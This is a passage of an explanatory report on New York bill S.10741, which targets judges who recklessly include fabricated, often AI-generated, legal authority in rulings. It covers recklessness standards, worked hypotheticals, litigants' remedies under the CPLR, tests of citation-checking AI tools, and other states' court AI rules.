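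Impeaching a judge takes at least 76 of the Assembly's 150 votes. The senators, the Court of Appeals judges and the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, then try the case. Once the Assembly delivers the charges, the judge may not hear cases unless acquitted. A conviction removes the judge from office, and the court may also ban the judge from holding any public office in the state. New York has rarely impeached a judge. The best-known case is that of George Barnard, a Supreme Court justice convicted in 1872 after the fall of William Tweed's corrupt political machine.

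The referral to the Assembly that Bot Mutiny reports would add a recipient to the referrals the Commission already makes. The Commission has to refer a matter to others when it calls for action within their powers. The statute as it stood in January 2026, published on the legal website FindLaw, lists court administrators, the appeals courts, the governor and prosecutors among the recipients, but not the Assembly.

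The Assembly would learn little from a referral, since the findings and the record become public once the Commission has determined a sanction and served it on the judge. A referral could add information only if it covered confidential findings, such as those behind a letter of caution. It is unclear from Bot Mutiny's summary whether referrals would cover these.

A referral would also be odd because the Commission can remove a judge itself, by a vote of six members and subject to review by the Court of Appeals. If it censured a judge and then wrote to the Assembly, it would be asking legislators to consider a penalty it had just decided against. Some Court of Appeals judges might already have reviewed the censure, and if the Assembly impeached, they would have to try the same judge alongside the senators. The only practical reason for a referral is that impeachment can lead to a wider ban.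 A judge removed through the Commission can't return to the bench, while one convicted by the impeachment court can also be barred from other offices, such as district attorney.

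## When would a judge's mistake count as reckless?

Neither detailed account of S.10741 includes a definition of "recklessly". The nearest guide is section 15.05 of New York's Penal Law, which defines the word for crimes. Under that section, a person acts recklessly when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, and a reasonable person would have behaved very differently. Criminal negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the person fails to notice it. A person acts knowingly when they are aware that the relevant fact is true. Ordinary negligence is a lack of reasonable care, which can lead to a lawsuit but not usually to a conviction.

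The Penal Law does not govern judicial discipline, so the Commission on Judicial Conduct, and eventually the Court of Appeals, could interpret recklessness in Hinchey's bill differently. The Penal Law still gives a usable scale for comparison. The table applies that scale to a signed ruling that cites one invented case.

| State of mind | What happened in chambers | Violation of S.10741? |
|---|---|---|
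| Innocent error | The law clerk reported having read the case and showed the judge a convincing copy | No |
| Negligence | The judge assumed, without asking, that the clerk had looked up the case | No |
| Recklessness | The judge knew that a chatbot had supplied the case and that nobody had looked it up | Yes, if the case is material |
| Knowledge | The judge searched for the case, learned that it does not exist, and left it in | Yes, if the case is material |

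Most disputes would be about whether the judge was negligent or reckless. The ruling would look the same either way, so the Commission would need evidence from chambers. Its staff would have to prove only that recklessness was more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

### A bad reading or a false description

The test also leaves unclear when a judge's description of a real case is false enough to count as fabricated authority. A Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, illustrates the problem, although it concerned a lawyer. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool, and five days later the other side reported invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. He filed a corrected version the next day. According to Vice Chancellor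 Will (2026), the lawyer had merely deleted the quotation marks and kept the false statements.

One surviving sentence cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, to show that Delaware courts recognize that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have financial interests aligned with the company's. Will did not find that idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. The lawyer had insisted that his cases were real and supported his arguments.

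Suppose a New York judge copied that sentence into a ruling. It would be fabricated authority under Bot Mutiny's wider definition, but not as the Queens Daily Eagle describes the term, because *Perconti* exists. If the newspaper's description were right, an invented quotation from a real case would stop being fabricated authority once the judge removed the quotation marks.

A reader can see that the idea is missing from *Perconti* without interpreting the decision. The same is true of the decisions whose outcomes Judge Neals reported backwards in his opinion. By contrast, a judge who writes that a precedent about apartment leases also applies to shops may be wrong, but has not described the case falsely, because the rule is in the decision and the dispute is about how far it extends.

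A workable test would be whether the judge can point to a passage that a competent lawyer could read in context as support. If so, the complaint belongs on appeal, however weak the reading. This would fit *Matter of LaBelle*, in which the Court of Appeals held that choosing one reading of an ambiguous statute could not be misconduct. It would also protect a judge who honestly stretched a settled precedent, whichever version of the bill's good-faith exclusion is correct.

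The words "in context" matter because a judge can quote a decision accurately but leave out the next sentence, in which the court retracts the point. Presenting a dissenting judge's view as the court's holding is also a false description, even if every quoted word is genuine. A judge who accurately describes a decision that a higher court has since overruled has not described it falsely, but has made a mistake about the current law, and the losing side can appeal.

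The opposite error is a true statement of law with a faulty citation. A Delaware trial judge fined a lawyer $25,000 partly for giving the wrong case name and citation for an otherwise accurate statement, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Enforcement of Legal Ethics* (2012). The state's supreme court threw out the fine. A New York judge who made that mistake could rely on the bill's exclusion for immaterial clerical errors, as long as a real case supported the statement.

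*Leiske* is a less useful guide to recklessness. On November 13, 2026, the vice chancellor ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 for "a lack of care" in failing to verify the brief but did not penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

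A lack of care is negligence, which would not be enough under Hinchey's bill. It was enough in Delaware because courts there judge a lawyer's conduct objectively, by what a reasonable lawyer would have done rather than what the lawyer was thinking (McNally, 2012, *Delaware Supreme Court Settles Attorney Sanction Rules*). Will, however, quotes a federal court in Alabama that had found "recklessness in the extreme" when a lawyer filed unverified AI citations (*Johnson v. Dunn*, 2025). The label evidently depends on the court and the details, so the Commission could find support in the decisions about lawyers for either negligence or recklessness.

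The corrected brief in *Leiske* looks worse than the original because the lawyer kept the statements even though he knew by then that the AI tool had produced false quotations from these cases. If a judge learned from a party's letter that a ruling misdescribed a precedent and then reissued it with the same description, the judge would have great difficulty claiming mere carelessness.

*Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the side that filed the false statements still won the fee dispute. The vice chancellor ruled for it on February 2, after both sides had written to her about the errors, so the result did not depend on the false statements. Under the bill's broad definition, false statements in a New York ruling could be material even if the result did not depend on them.

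### An intern's secret use of a chatbot

If a New York judge had issued Neals's opinion in *CorMedix*, most of the bill's test would be easy to apply. An opinion that denies a motion is an adjudicative writing. The invented quotations from court decisions and the reversed outcomes are fabricated authority. They are material because they made the judge's conclusion look better supported than it was.

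The case would probably fail because the judge's state of mind fell short of recklessness. The intern used ChatGPT secretly and against chambers rules, so the judge had no particular reason to suspect it. Giving the rule only orally and supervising the intern too loosely would be careless at most. The answer would change if the judge had approved the draft's release knowing that it had skipped its usual review. If the judge had never approved the draft, it would also be doubtful that the judge had "included" anything in it.

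None of the exclusions would help Neals, since reporting the wrong winner of a case is neither an interpretation nor a typing error. Under the bill's factors, the number of errors would count against him, but withdrawing the opinion the day after the company's lawyers wrote to him would count in his favor. The Commission would need to consider these factors only if it first found recklessness.

If a judge says a draft went out by mistake, the Commission should look for evidence, and its investigators could check the account against the court's filing records. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who gave a court that explanation for fabricated quotations without disclosing that he had used AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor. Neals and Wingate gave similar explanations but did disclose the AI use, and there is no evidence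 that their explanations were untrue.

### A clerk's unchecked draft

The only known fabricated legal authority in Judge Wingate's order is the false text of the Mississippi statute. It is plainly material, because the order blocked that statute, and no exclusion would apply.

A New York judge in this position would be reckless if the judge knew that the clerk had drafted the order with an AI tool and that nobody had checked it against the sources. Wingate's letter doesn't establish that he knew either fact. A judge who knew neither would be seriously negligent, since a judge who blocks a law should at least have its text at hand. Wingate replaced the order after three days, which would count in a judge's favor under the factor for prompt correction. As reported, that factor doesn't cover how soon a judge explains the error, which took Wingate about three months.

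S.10741 would hold judges to a lower standard than courts already apply to the lawyers who appear before them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) held that a senior lawyer had violated her obligations by not reading the cases in a memorandum that a junior lawyer had prepared using AI. It held that her local co-counsel had also violated his by signing the memorandum at her request without reading the cases. Will likewise wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. Under the bill, a judge who trusted a clerk in the same way would normally be safe.

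### A proposed order that the judge signs

A judge who signs a lawyer's draft adopts its citations, and if the order rests on invented cases, as in *Shahid v. Esaam*, those citations are likely to be material. The judge's state of mind depends on whether the other side saw the draft. If it did and raised no objection, the judge had some reason to trust the draft, though less if that side had no lawyer. If it did not, only an advocate with an interest in the result had vouched for the draft.

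A judge would be reckless to sign an order without checking it after the opposing lawyer had warned that a case could not be found, or if the same lawyer had filed invented cases before. Without either warning sign, signing one unchecked order would usually be negligent rather than reckless. The June 2026 Georgia order applied the wrong law and ignored binding precedent. A competent judge should have noticed those errors, but a judge who did not notice them would not be reckless, because he or she was not consciously disregarding anything. The existing conduct rules cover that failure of competence, but Hinchey's bill does not.

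Time pressure would probably reduce the penalty. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities but fined only two of them. The third was a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A judge with a crowded calendar could make a similar plea, but can usually delay signing an order until someone has looked up the cases.

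### A judge's own use of a chatbot

A New York judge is reckless if he or she asks Copilot Chat for precedents, pastes the answer into an opinion and signs it, knowing that nobody has checked the citations. The judge has been warned about invented cases in compulsory training and in the court system's policy. If an invented case turns out to be material, the judge has violated the bill. The test is harder to apply to the Oklahoma judge who admitted issuing fictitious AI-generated citations, because the Queens Daily Eagle does not report whether that judge used the tool personally.

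A judge who confirms that each case exists but doesn't read it is harder to classify. The judge has dealt with the best-known risk, and if the chatbot has misdescribed a real case, the judge may honestly have believed that finding the case was enough. The Commission would probably call this negligence the first time, unless the judge's training had covered false descriptions of real cases. The court system could remove that defense by covering them in its next course.

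### Two invented judges

Judge Alder and Judge Birch are invented, as are their cases.

Judge Alder refuses to dismiss a lawsuit over an unpaid construction bill. The ruling, which a law clerk drafted with an approved AI tool, cites twelve cases. Alder's written procedure required the clerk to open every case in Westlaw and initial it on a list. The clerk initialed all twelve but never opened one of them, which does not exist. It was one of three cases cited for the same undisputed rule. The losing lawyer reports the error on Monday, and on Wednesday Alder issues a corrected ruling that explains it.

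Alder has not violated S.10741. The invented case is fabricated authority in an adjudicative writing, but its materiality is debatable, since two real cases support the same rule. The Commission doesn't need to settle that question, because Alder had good reason to believe the clerk had checked the list. Correcting the ruling in two days is to Alder's credit, but it doesn't affect the charge, because it could not change what Alder knew when signing the ruling.

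But Alder would have been reckless if all twelve citations had come from a chatbot and Alder had opened none of them. If each had a 2 percent chance of being invented, and the errors were independent, there would be about one chance in five that at least one was invented. Looking up twelve cases takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, so the risk would be hard to justify. The outcome would then depend on whether the invented case was material. If it was, Alder's quick correction would favor the lightest response, probably a confidential letter of caution. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who disclosed his AI errors quickly and took full responsibility, but warned him that further mistakes might bring sanctions.

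Judge Birch signs lawyers' draft orders without having anyone look up the citations. In March an appeals court reverses one of these orders because it rests on two cases that do not exist. Birch's supervising judge then recommends in writing that someone in chambers check every draft. Birch changes nothing and signs nine more drafts by the end of June. Two of them cite invented cases. One of those two dismisses an injured worker's claim as too late, and its only authority for the deadline is an invented case.

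Birch has violated the bill. By signing the draft, Birch adopted the invented deadline case, which was plainly material because the dismissal depended on it. The violation was reckless rather than knowing, because Birch did not know that this case was false but knew from experience that lawyers' drafts could contain invented cases, and ignored advice on a simple precaution. No exclusion applies. The factors are nearly all unfavorable, since Birch repeated the error, it changed the result, and Birch did not use the checking procedure that the supervising judge had recommended. A censure would be reasonable. Removal seems too severe unless Birch kept signing unchecked drafts or refused to cooperate with the Commission, as the judge in *O'Connor* did.

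The warning in March matters most, because after it Birch could not plausibly plead ignorance. When a petitioner's motion contained false authorities, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) imposed no sanction but told him to consider himself warned and required a certification with each later filing. After that, he could not plausibly plead ignorance either.

### A judge who never checks

Birch could still be found reckless even after receiving no warning and having no idea that any lawyer had used AI. The relevant risk is that a citation is false, whether a chatbot or a dishonest lawyer invented it. A judge who knows that lawyers sometimes file invented cases, and that nobody in chambers checks the citations, is aware of that risk.

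The judge's best answer is that the risk was too small to be "substantial". Known cases of false citations in New York filings are few for so large a court system, even if many others went unnoticed. This answer is persuasive for one draft from a reliable lawyer, but much weaker for a judge who signs hundreds of drafts a year, because a small risk repeated that often makes a false citation likely eventually.

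A judge could also claim never to have heard that lawyers file invented cases. Under the Penal Law's definition, honest ignorance is a defense to recklessness, so judges who know less about the problem would have more protection. A New York judge could plausibly be unaware of it, because the court system requires its initial AI training only for people who use AI tools. Justice Kevins rejected a similar excuse from a supervising lawyer in *Cassata*, but the rule she applied doesn't require recklessness. A judge who suspected a problem and deliberately avoided looking would have a much weaker defense, since criminal courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

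The Court of Appeals has used a different standard in civil cases. In *Saarinen v. Kerr* (1994), which concerned police driving, it described recklessness as disregard of a "known or obvious" risk so great that harm was highly probable. If the Commission applied that standard, a judge who failed to notice an obvious risk could still be found reckless, but the Commission would have to show a much greater chance of harm. It could therefore be easier or harder than under the Penal Law to find that a judge who never checks was reckless.

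When she reintroduces the bill, Hinchey could settle the matter by defining recklessness to include signing rulings without any procedure for checking citations. That definition would cover ignorant judges as well as indifferent ones. It would also move the bill closer to punishing negligence, and judges would want to know what counts as a procedure. Looking up every case the ruling cites would be a sensible minimum.

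### Invented facts and parties

The bill would not cover false statements about the lawsuit itself, even if the judge was reckless in making them. Most of the errors in Wingate's order were of this kind.

The line between law and fact can produce odd results. Suppose a judge writes that a tenant in an earlier decision won because he had paid the rent in cash. If the earlier court found no such thing, the bill applies because the judge has misdescribed a precedent, but it wouldn't apply if the judge invented the same fact about the tenant in the present case. An invented clause in the parties' lease would also fall outside the bill, because a lease is evidence and not a source of law, even though the clause could decide the case more directly than any precedent. It is less clear whether the bill covers an invented earlier order in the same lawsuit. Courts generally follow their own earlier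 rulings in a case, so such an order is arguably legal authority.

The Commission could still charge a judge over invented facts under the existing rules on competence and diligence. But the bill's named offense would not cover those facts, even if the same careless use of a tool had also produced a false citation.

Closing the gap would take careful wording. If the bill prohibited "fabricated facts", losing parties would apply the phrase to any finding they disputed. Trial judges have to decide which witness to believe, and the side they disbelieve often thinks the finding is made up. A narrower rule could cover material statements about the court record that have no source in it, such as a reference to a declaration nobody filed or to testimony missing from the transcript. An investigator could check for these by searching the file, much as one checks for an invented case by searching a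 database. The same rule could cover the quotations that Neals's opinion falsely attributed to CorMedix's directors and officers.

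## What can a party do if a ruling cites law that does not exist?

If a judge dismisses a contractor's lawsuit because of an invented precedent and the Commission later censures the judge, the lawsuit stays dismissed. S.10741 would not automatically reverse a faulty ruling, according to Bot Mutiny, and neither detailed account of the bill mentions a right to damages. The contractor could not sue the judge for damages either, because American judges are immune from such suits for nearly everything they do in deciding cases.

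Waiting for the Commission would also be a mistake, because it can take years to reach a determination, while a party usually has 30 days to challenge a ruling in court. The contractor has to find the false citation quickly and then use the same procedures as for any other legal error.

### How to check a ruling

The contractor's lawyer can begin by looking up the volume and page in a citation. If a different case starts there, the citation is wrong. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation that placed *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348. A decision does start on that page, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

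A wrong number may be a typing error, so the lawyer should next search for the case by name and by docket number, the number the court gave the lawsuit. If those searches also fail in a database that should contain the decision, the case is probably invented. Finding the name does not prove that the case exists, because an invented case can appear in real decisions that punish someone for citing it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw puts a note above such decisions warning that the unverified citations "are not attributable to the Court".

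These searches catch only invented cases. To catch an invented quotation, the lawyer can search the decision's text for a few distinctive words from the quotation. To catch a false description, the lawyer must find out what the court had to decide, who won and why, and compare that with the point the judge cited the case to support.

Most of this checking is free for New York cases. The Law Reporting Bureau's *New York Official Reports* service provides free access to published decisions from 1847 on. The Bureau also offers PDFs of the bound volumes since 1999, so a reader can check the exact page. The Bureau publishes every state appellate decision but only selected trial court decisions, so a trial ruling missing from the service may still be real.

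For decisions from federal courts and other states, the nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free database called CourtListener. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a tool that checks the citations in about 50 pages of text at a time against some 18.1 million citations. A "not found" result means only that the decision is not in CourtListener. Using the tool requires programming, but anyone can search the website by hand. The tool doesn't check statutes, but New York's are free on the State Senate's website.

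### How well automated checkers work

Clearbrief sells lawyers a citation checker that works inside Microsoft Word, according to the ABA Journal. There are also free options. In *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) announced a connector that lets the AI model Claude search the CourtListener database and verify citations.

Tools that only look up each citation can raise false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid launches CiteCheck AI, a fail safe against AI citation hallucinations* (2025) reports that the checker caught the citations its reviewer had made up but also flagged real ones. Some of the real citations had only a Westlaw number, which CourtListener could not match, and others had abbreviated case names.

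Liu and colleagues tested AI models that could search legal databases step by step. They took 1,000 excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had held, most of which were wrong. On a sample of this material, GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors, but about 60 percent of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.8, in a different setup, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and about 25 percent of its alarms were false. In an ordinary ruling, where far fewer citations are wrong, false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

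GPT-5 caught 95.2 percent of the altered quotations and 83.2 percent of the false descriptions, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers. Of 132 correct citations that CourtListener did not contain, GPT-5 flagged a quarter as false and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two-thirds. A party who relied on such a result could wrongly accuse a judge of inventing a case.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a legal passage and the text it cited. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the models detected the swap at least 93 percent of the time. When only the page number changed, they detected between 37 and 61 percent of the errors in court opinions. A wrong page number is not fabricated law, but detecting one, like detecting a false description, requires comparing the page with the writer's claim.

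The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5 percent of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1 percent of the valid citations in court opinions. GPT-4o caught 60.6 percent but flagged 34.9 percent of the valid citations. At those rates, in a ruling with 20 correct citations, Claude would wrongly flag about one and GPT-4o about seven. The models' explanations were also unreliable. For roughly two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed, its explanation referred to an express statement that was not on the page.

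Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current error rates are probably lower. Even so, a party can rely on a checker only to decide which citations to open first. Any motion should attach the page itself, not a chatbot's report about it.

### Going back to the judge

New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules (CPLR) give the losing side in a civil case several ways to challenge a ruling. Criminal cases have separate rules.

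| Route | Deadline | What the party must show |
|---|---|---|
| Request to correct the ruling | None fixed | A slip that does not affect a party's substantial rights |
| Motion to reargue | 30 days | The judge overlooked or misapprehended law or facts |
| Appeal | 30 days | An error that affected the result |
| Motion to vacate for an opponent's misconduct | A reasonable time | Fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct by the other side |

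Both 30-day periods start when one party, usually the winner, serves the other with a copy of the order and written notice that the clerk has entered it. The rules are in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 2221* for reargument and *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 5513* for appeals.

The cheapest step is a letter to the judge, copied to the other side, that identifies the false citation and asks for a corrected ruling. A letter led Neals to withdraw his opinion the next day. But a judge's power to correct an order covers only minor errors, so it would allow a judge to delete one invented case from a list of real ones, but not to change who won. The bill's factor for prompt correction would give judges another reason to answer such letters.

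A motion to reargue can change the result. It goes to the judge who signed the order, according to JDBar's *CPLR 2221*. A judge who applied a rule from a nonexistent case has surely misapprehended the law. The motion is harder to win if the winner's brief cited the invented case and the loser never challenged it. A party cannot use reargument to make new arguments, as a judge explained in an order on the law firm Rivkin Radler's website (2020). The loser's best answer is that judges must apply real law whether or not anyone objects.

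The judge in that order also cited *Liss v. Trans Auto Systems* (1986), in which the Court of Appeals held that a trial court may reconsider its earlier order even after the deadline. But a party can't insist on this, and judges do enforce the time limit. In a 2026 Civil Court case on FindLaw, the defendant's January motion to reargue was untimely because the plaintiff had mailed the notice the previous August. Judge Alan Marin pointed out in one case that after a trial without a jury, the motion falls under CPLR 4404(b) and the party has only 15 days from the decision.

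A party that moves to reargue can lose its right to appeal by waiting for the judge's answer. The motion does not extend the time to appeal, and a party cannot appeal from its denial, as an appeals court confirmed in a 2019 decision on the New York State courts' website. A party that moves to reargue on day 10 and loses on day 45 is too late to appeal unless it has already filed a notice of appeal. The safe course is to file that notice, a short document, within the same 30 days.

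### When an appeal would change the result

Counsel Stack's *US Bank N.A. v. Javier* describes the deadline for that notice as "nonwaivable and jurisdictional", so the appeals court generally can't hear a late appeal even if the winning party doesn't object.

Appeals judges decide questions of law for themselves, so they would disregard the invented case and apply the real law. Suppose a judge dismissed the contractor's claim for an unpaid bill as too late, citing an invented case for a four-year deadline. New York's actual deadline for most contract claims is six years. If the contractor sued after five years, the false citation changed the result, and the appeals court should reverse. If the contractor sued after seven, the claim was late anyway, and the court would affirm. It could also affirm on a different ground, such as a valid release the contractor had signed, if the other side had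 raised it and the record supported it.

The outcome is less predictable when the law left the judge a choice, such as whether to excuse a late filing or how much to award in legal fees. Nobody can be sure what the judge would have decided without the invented case. New York's Appellate Division can make the choice itself, or it can send the case back, as the Georgia Court of Appeals did in *Shahid*.

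Filing an appeal does not ordinarily stop the winner from enforcing the order. A tenant appealing an eviction, for example, also has to ask a court for a stay, which suspends enforcement until judges decide the appeal.

### Reopening an old ruling

A party who discovers the false citation after the 30 days can still move to vacate the ruling, which means asking the court that issued it to cancel it. Under the New York State Senate's *Rule 5015. Relief from judgment or order*, the court may do so "upon such terms as may be just". The grounds listed in FindLaw's text of the rule include "fraud, misrepresentation, or other misconduct of an adverse party". That could cover a winner whose lawyer put the invented case in a brief or proposed order, though the lawyer may reply that the mistake was careless rather than dishonest. This ground has no specific time limit, but the party must act within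 a reasonable time, according to New York Civil Practice (2013).

The misconduct ground does not fit if the judge's own clerk or chatbot invented the case, because the other side did nothing wrong. The grounds in CPLR 5015 are not exhaustive, according to a decision on Leagle, so a court could still vacate the ruling in the interest of justice. But New York courts use that power sparingly and do not let parties use it as a late appeal of a legal error, so the party would have to argue that relying on a nonexistent case is worse than an ordinary legal error.

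Someone who lost by failing to respond to the lawsuit usually can't appeal and must first move to vacate the judgment. A motion based on excusable default must come within one year after the judgment is served with notice of its entry.

If the court vacates a judgment, it may order restitution, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 5015*. The winner might have to pay back money collected under the judgment. Restitution is the closest these rules come to compensation, although a party can also seek costs under Part 130 if the other side's lawyer supplied the false case.

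### Complaining to the Commission

A party can complain to the Commission without hiring a lawyer or paying a fee. The signed complaint should identify the judge, the court and the case, attach the ruling, and list each false citation with the searches that failed to find it. If the judge misdescribed a real case, the complainant should attach that decision and mark the relevant passage. Evidence of what the judge knew, such as an earlier letter warning that nobody could find the case, is especially useful.

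Because the proceedings are confidential, the complainant will probably learn little beyond whether the Commission dismissed the complaint or publicly disciplined the judge. If the Commission sends the judge a letter of caution, the complainant may never find out what it concluded.

The pending proposal to make formal charges public would rarely help a party with the lawsuit, because the time to appeal would normally have run out long before the charges became public. A complaint does not extend any court deadline or take the judge off the case, so a party with motions still before that judge may prefer to wait before filing one.

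### Parties without lawyers

Liu and colleagues argue that people who represent themselves are the most likely to rely on AI for drafting and the least likely to have access to commercial legal databases, which can charge up to $100 per query. They contrast the United States with Canada, where a tribunal wrote that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free national database. New York resembles Canada more than most states do, because its published decisions are free. Free access is lacking for unpublished trial rulings, federal cases missing from CourtListener, and decisions with only a Westlaw number.

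Cases are free to look up, but it is harder to know that a judge's citation might need checking. A tenant who has just lost has little reason to suspect an error and has 30 days to find it, work out whether it matters, and file the right papers. Looking up a case takes no legal training, but telling whether the judge described it fairly often does. The court system could help by linking every citation in a ruling to a free copy of the decision. A missing link would show the tenant which citation to check, and the clerk who couldn't create the link would probably notice the problem first.

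### Should the bill include a remedy?

S.10741 gives litigants no remedy, but New York law already gives them several. A party who discovers an invented case within 30 days can still move to reargue or appeal, and has little need for another remedy. The serious gap arises when chambers staff invented the case and the losing party discovers it after those deadlines have passed, because the winner has committed no misconduct that would justify reopening the case.

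Hinchey could close this gap by adding a ground to CPLR 5015 for rulings that rest on fabricated legal authority. Winning parties would object that they need to rely on a final judgment. A time limit would partly address that objection, as would requiring the losing party to show that the real law leads to a different result. She could also require a judge who learns of a false citation to notify every party, which would take almost no effort and would help the people least likely to find the error themselves.

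## How have other courts and legislatures responded?

Most American courts have responded to AI errors by advising judges to check their work, and legislatures have mostly regulated lawyers. No state appears to have a statute that makes fabricated authority in a ruling a form of judicial misconduct. Appeals courts have thrown out faulty orders, and in India and Brazil the authorities have also examined the conduct of judges who signed such orders.

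### Guidance for federal judges

In late July 2025 the federal judiciary sent its courts interim guidance on AI. Under the guidance, courts should review all AI-generated content, be wary of delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, and consider disclosing their use of AI, according to The Washington Times. The guidance allows judges and staff to use AI and covers how courts buy the tools and keep them secure, FedScoop reports.

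It is doubtful that the federal courts' AI guidance was a reaction to the faulty rulings of Judges Neals and Wingate, though MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* presents it as one. Wingate replaced his order on July 23, about a week before the guidance went out. The judiciary had set up its AI task force of judges, court executives, and IT and chambers staff earlier in the year, and the task force had probably started work on the text before anyone noticed the errors. Neither judge had the guidance when he issued his ruling, so the two cases aren't evidence of whether it works.

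The task force is also supposed to recommend new or updated policies. As of early December 2026, no permanent policy appears to have replaced the interim text, although Senator Grassley had called for formal measures more than a year earlier.

A federal judge who ignores the guidance faces no set penalty. Under a 1980 federal law, anyone may complain about a judge to the chief judge of the regional appeals court, and a council of judges can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. But the chief judge may dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A complaint about a false citation would therefore face the same objection as in New York, that the citation is a legal error for an appeals court to correct.

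New York could not fill this gap by extending S.10741 to the federal judges who sit in the state. The U.S. Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has held that states may not control the federal government's operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) it held that a state could not even require a federal mail driver to have a state driver's license. A state commission that censured a federal judge over an opinion would interfere far more. States also cannot remove federal judges with life tenure, who lose their office only if Congress impeaches and convicts them.

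### Court rules in California, Ohio and elsewhere

California has a binding court rule on AI, but it does not cover a judge's work in deciding cases. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains Rule 10.430, which took effect on September 1, 2025. Every state court that did not prohibit generative AI had until December 15 to adopt a policy on its use. Each policy must require people who use AI material to take reasonable steps to verify it and to correct any "erroneous or hallucinated output". It must also prohibit entering confidential information into public AI systems and require a label on any published work that consists entirely of AI output.

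The policy is required to cover judges only for tasks outside their "adjudicative role", such as drafting a speech or a staff memo. Standard 10.80 covers the use of AI in deciding cases and contains most of the same duties, but uses "should" where the rule uses "must". Under the standard, a judge should take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material others prepared on the judge's behalf, and consider whether to disclose it.

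A California law clerk who drafts an opinion with AI must check it, because the state's court AI policies cover staff "for any purpose", but the judge who signs the opinion is only advised to check it. New York's interim policy is stricter because it also requires judges to review AI output in their rulings. California is clearer about interns. Its definition of court staff includes volunteers and anyone else working on the court's behalf, so it plainly covers an unpaid law student.

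Both California texts apply only to AI material. A judge who copies an invented case from a brief may not know that a chatbot produced it, and neither text applies if a lawyer made the case up without AI. S.10741 would avoid this problem because its test covers false authority regardless of origin.

An Ohio rule in force since November 13, 2025 prohibits courts from using AI for substantive legal translation or for interpreting in legal proceedings, according to Court News Ohio's *Supreme Court Adopts Changes to Court Interpreter Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Ohio Justices Allow Courts to Use AI for Some Interpretations* (2025) reports that the ban covers legal forms, orders, documents that list probation conditions, and live captions. Courts may still use AI to translate hallway signs if they disclose it, with human review when possible.

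A ban of this kind is easy to apply because the use itself breaks the rule, so nobody has to prove that the translation was wrong or what the official was thinking. It also makes sense for translation, since a defendant who misunderstands a probation condition may go to jail for violating it, and an English-speaking judge may have no way to notice the mistake. Legal research is different because a judge can look up a citation. A similar ban on AI research would deprive judges of a useful tool and would not stop lawyers from filing papers with false citations.

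Ohio judges have only nonbinding advice on using AI for research and drafting. *Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers* (2026), a guide by the staff of the Ohio Board of Professional Conduct, recommends that judges do AI research only in established legal databases, check every citation and quotation as they would a first-year law clerk's, and avoid using AI for the first draft of a decision. It bases this advice on existing rules, above all the duty to perform judicial work competently and diligently. The guide mistakenly attributes the intern's use of ChatGPT to one federal judge's chambers and the strict ban on unauthorized AI to the other's, although both were in Neals's chambers.

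In September 2025, Arizona added a comment on judges' technical competence to its judicial conduct code, according to the law firm Joseph, Hollander & Craft. The firm is not sure that such a provision is necessary. It argues that a judge who uses a hallucinated case without checking it may well face discipline under the ordinary rules on competence and fitness, even if a lawyer supplied the case. This argument is close to the objection that S.10741 is redundant, and it has the same weakness, because a disciplinary body would still have to enforce those rules. The Arkansas Supreme Court has issued an order on AI and confidential court data, a subject that Hinchey's bill does not address.

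### California's statute, and the duty it dropped

California came closer than any other state to imposing a new AI duty on judges by statute, but it dropped that duty from the bill. Senator Thomas Umberg's SB 574 became law on September 30, 2026, after passing the Assembly 75–0 and the Senate 39–0. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), mostly covers lawyers and arbitrators. Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom parties use instead of a judge.

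Under SB 574, lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI, must take reasonable steps to verify its output, and must disclose to the court any use of it in documents they submit. New York's court system considered and rejected a similar disclosure duty. SB 574 also prohibits court papers from containing any citation, AI-generated or not, that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. A court can sanction a violation, but the lawyer generally has 21 days after notice to withdraw or correct the paper first.

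Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. If they want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must tell the parties beforehand and, where practical, let them comment.

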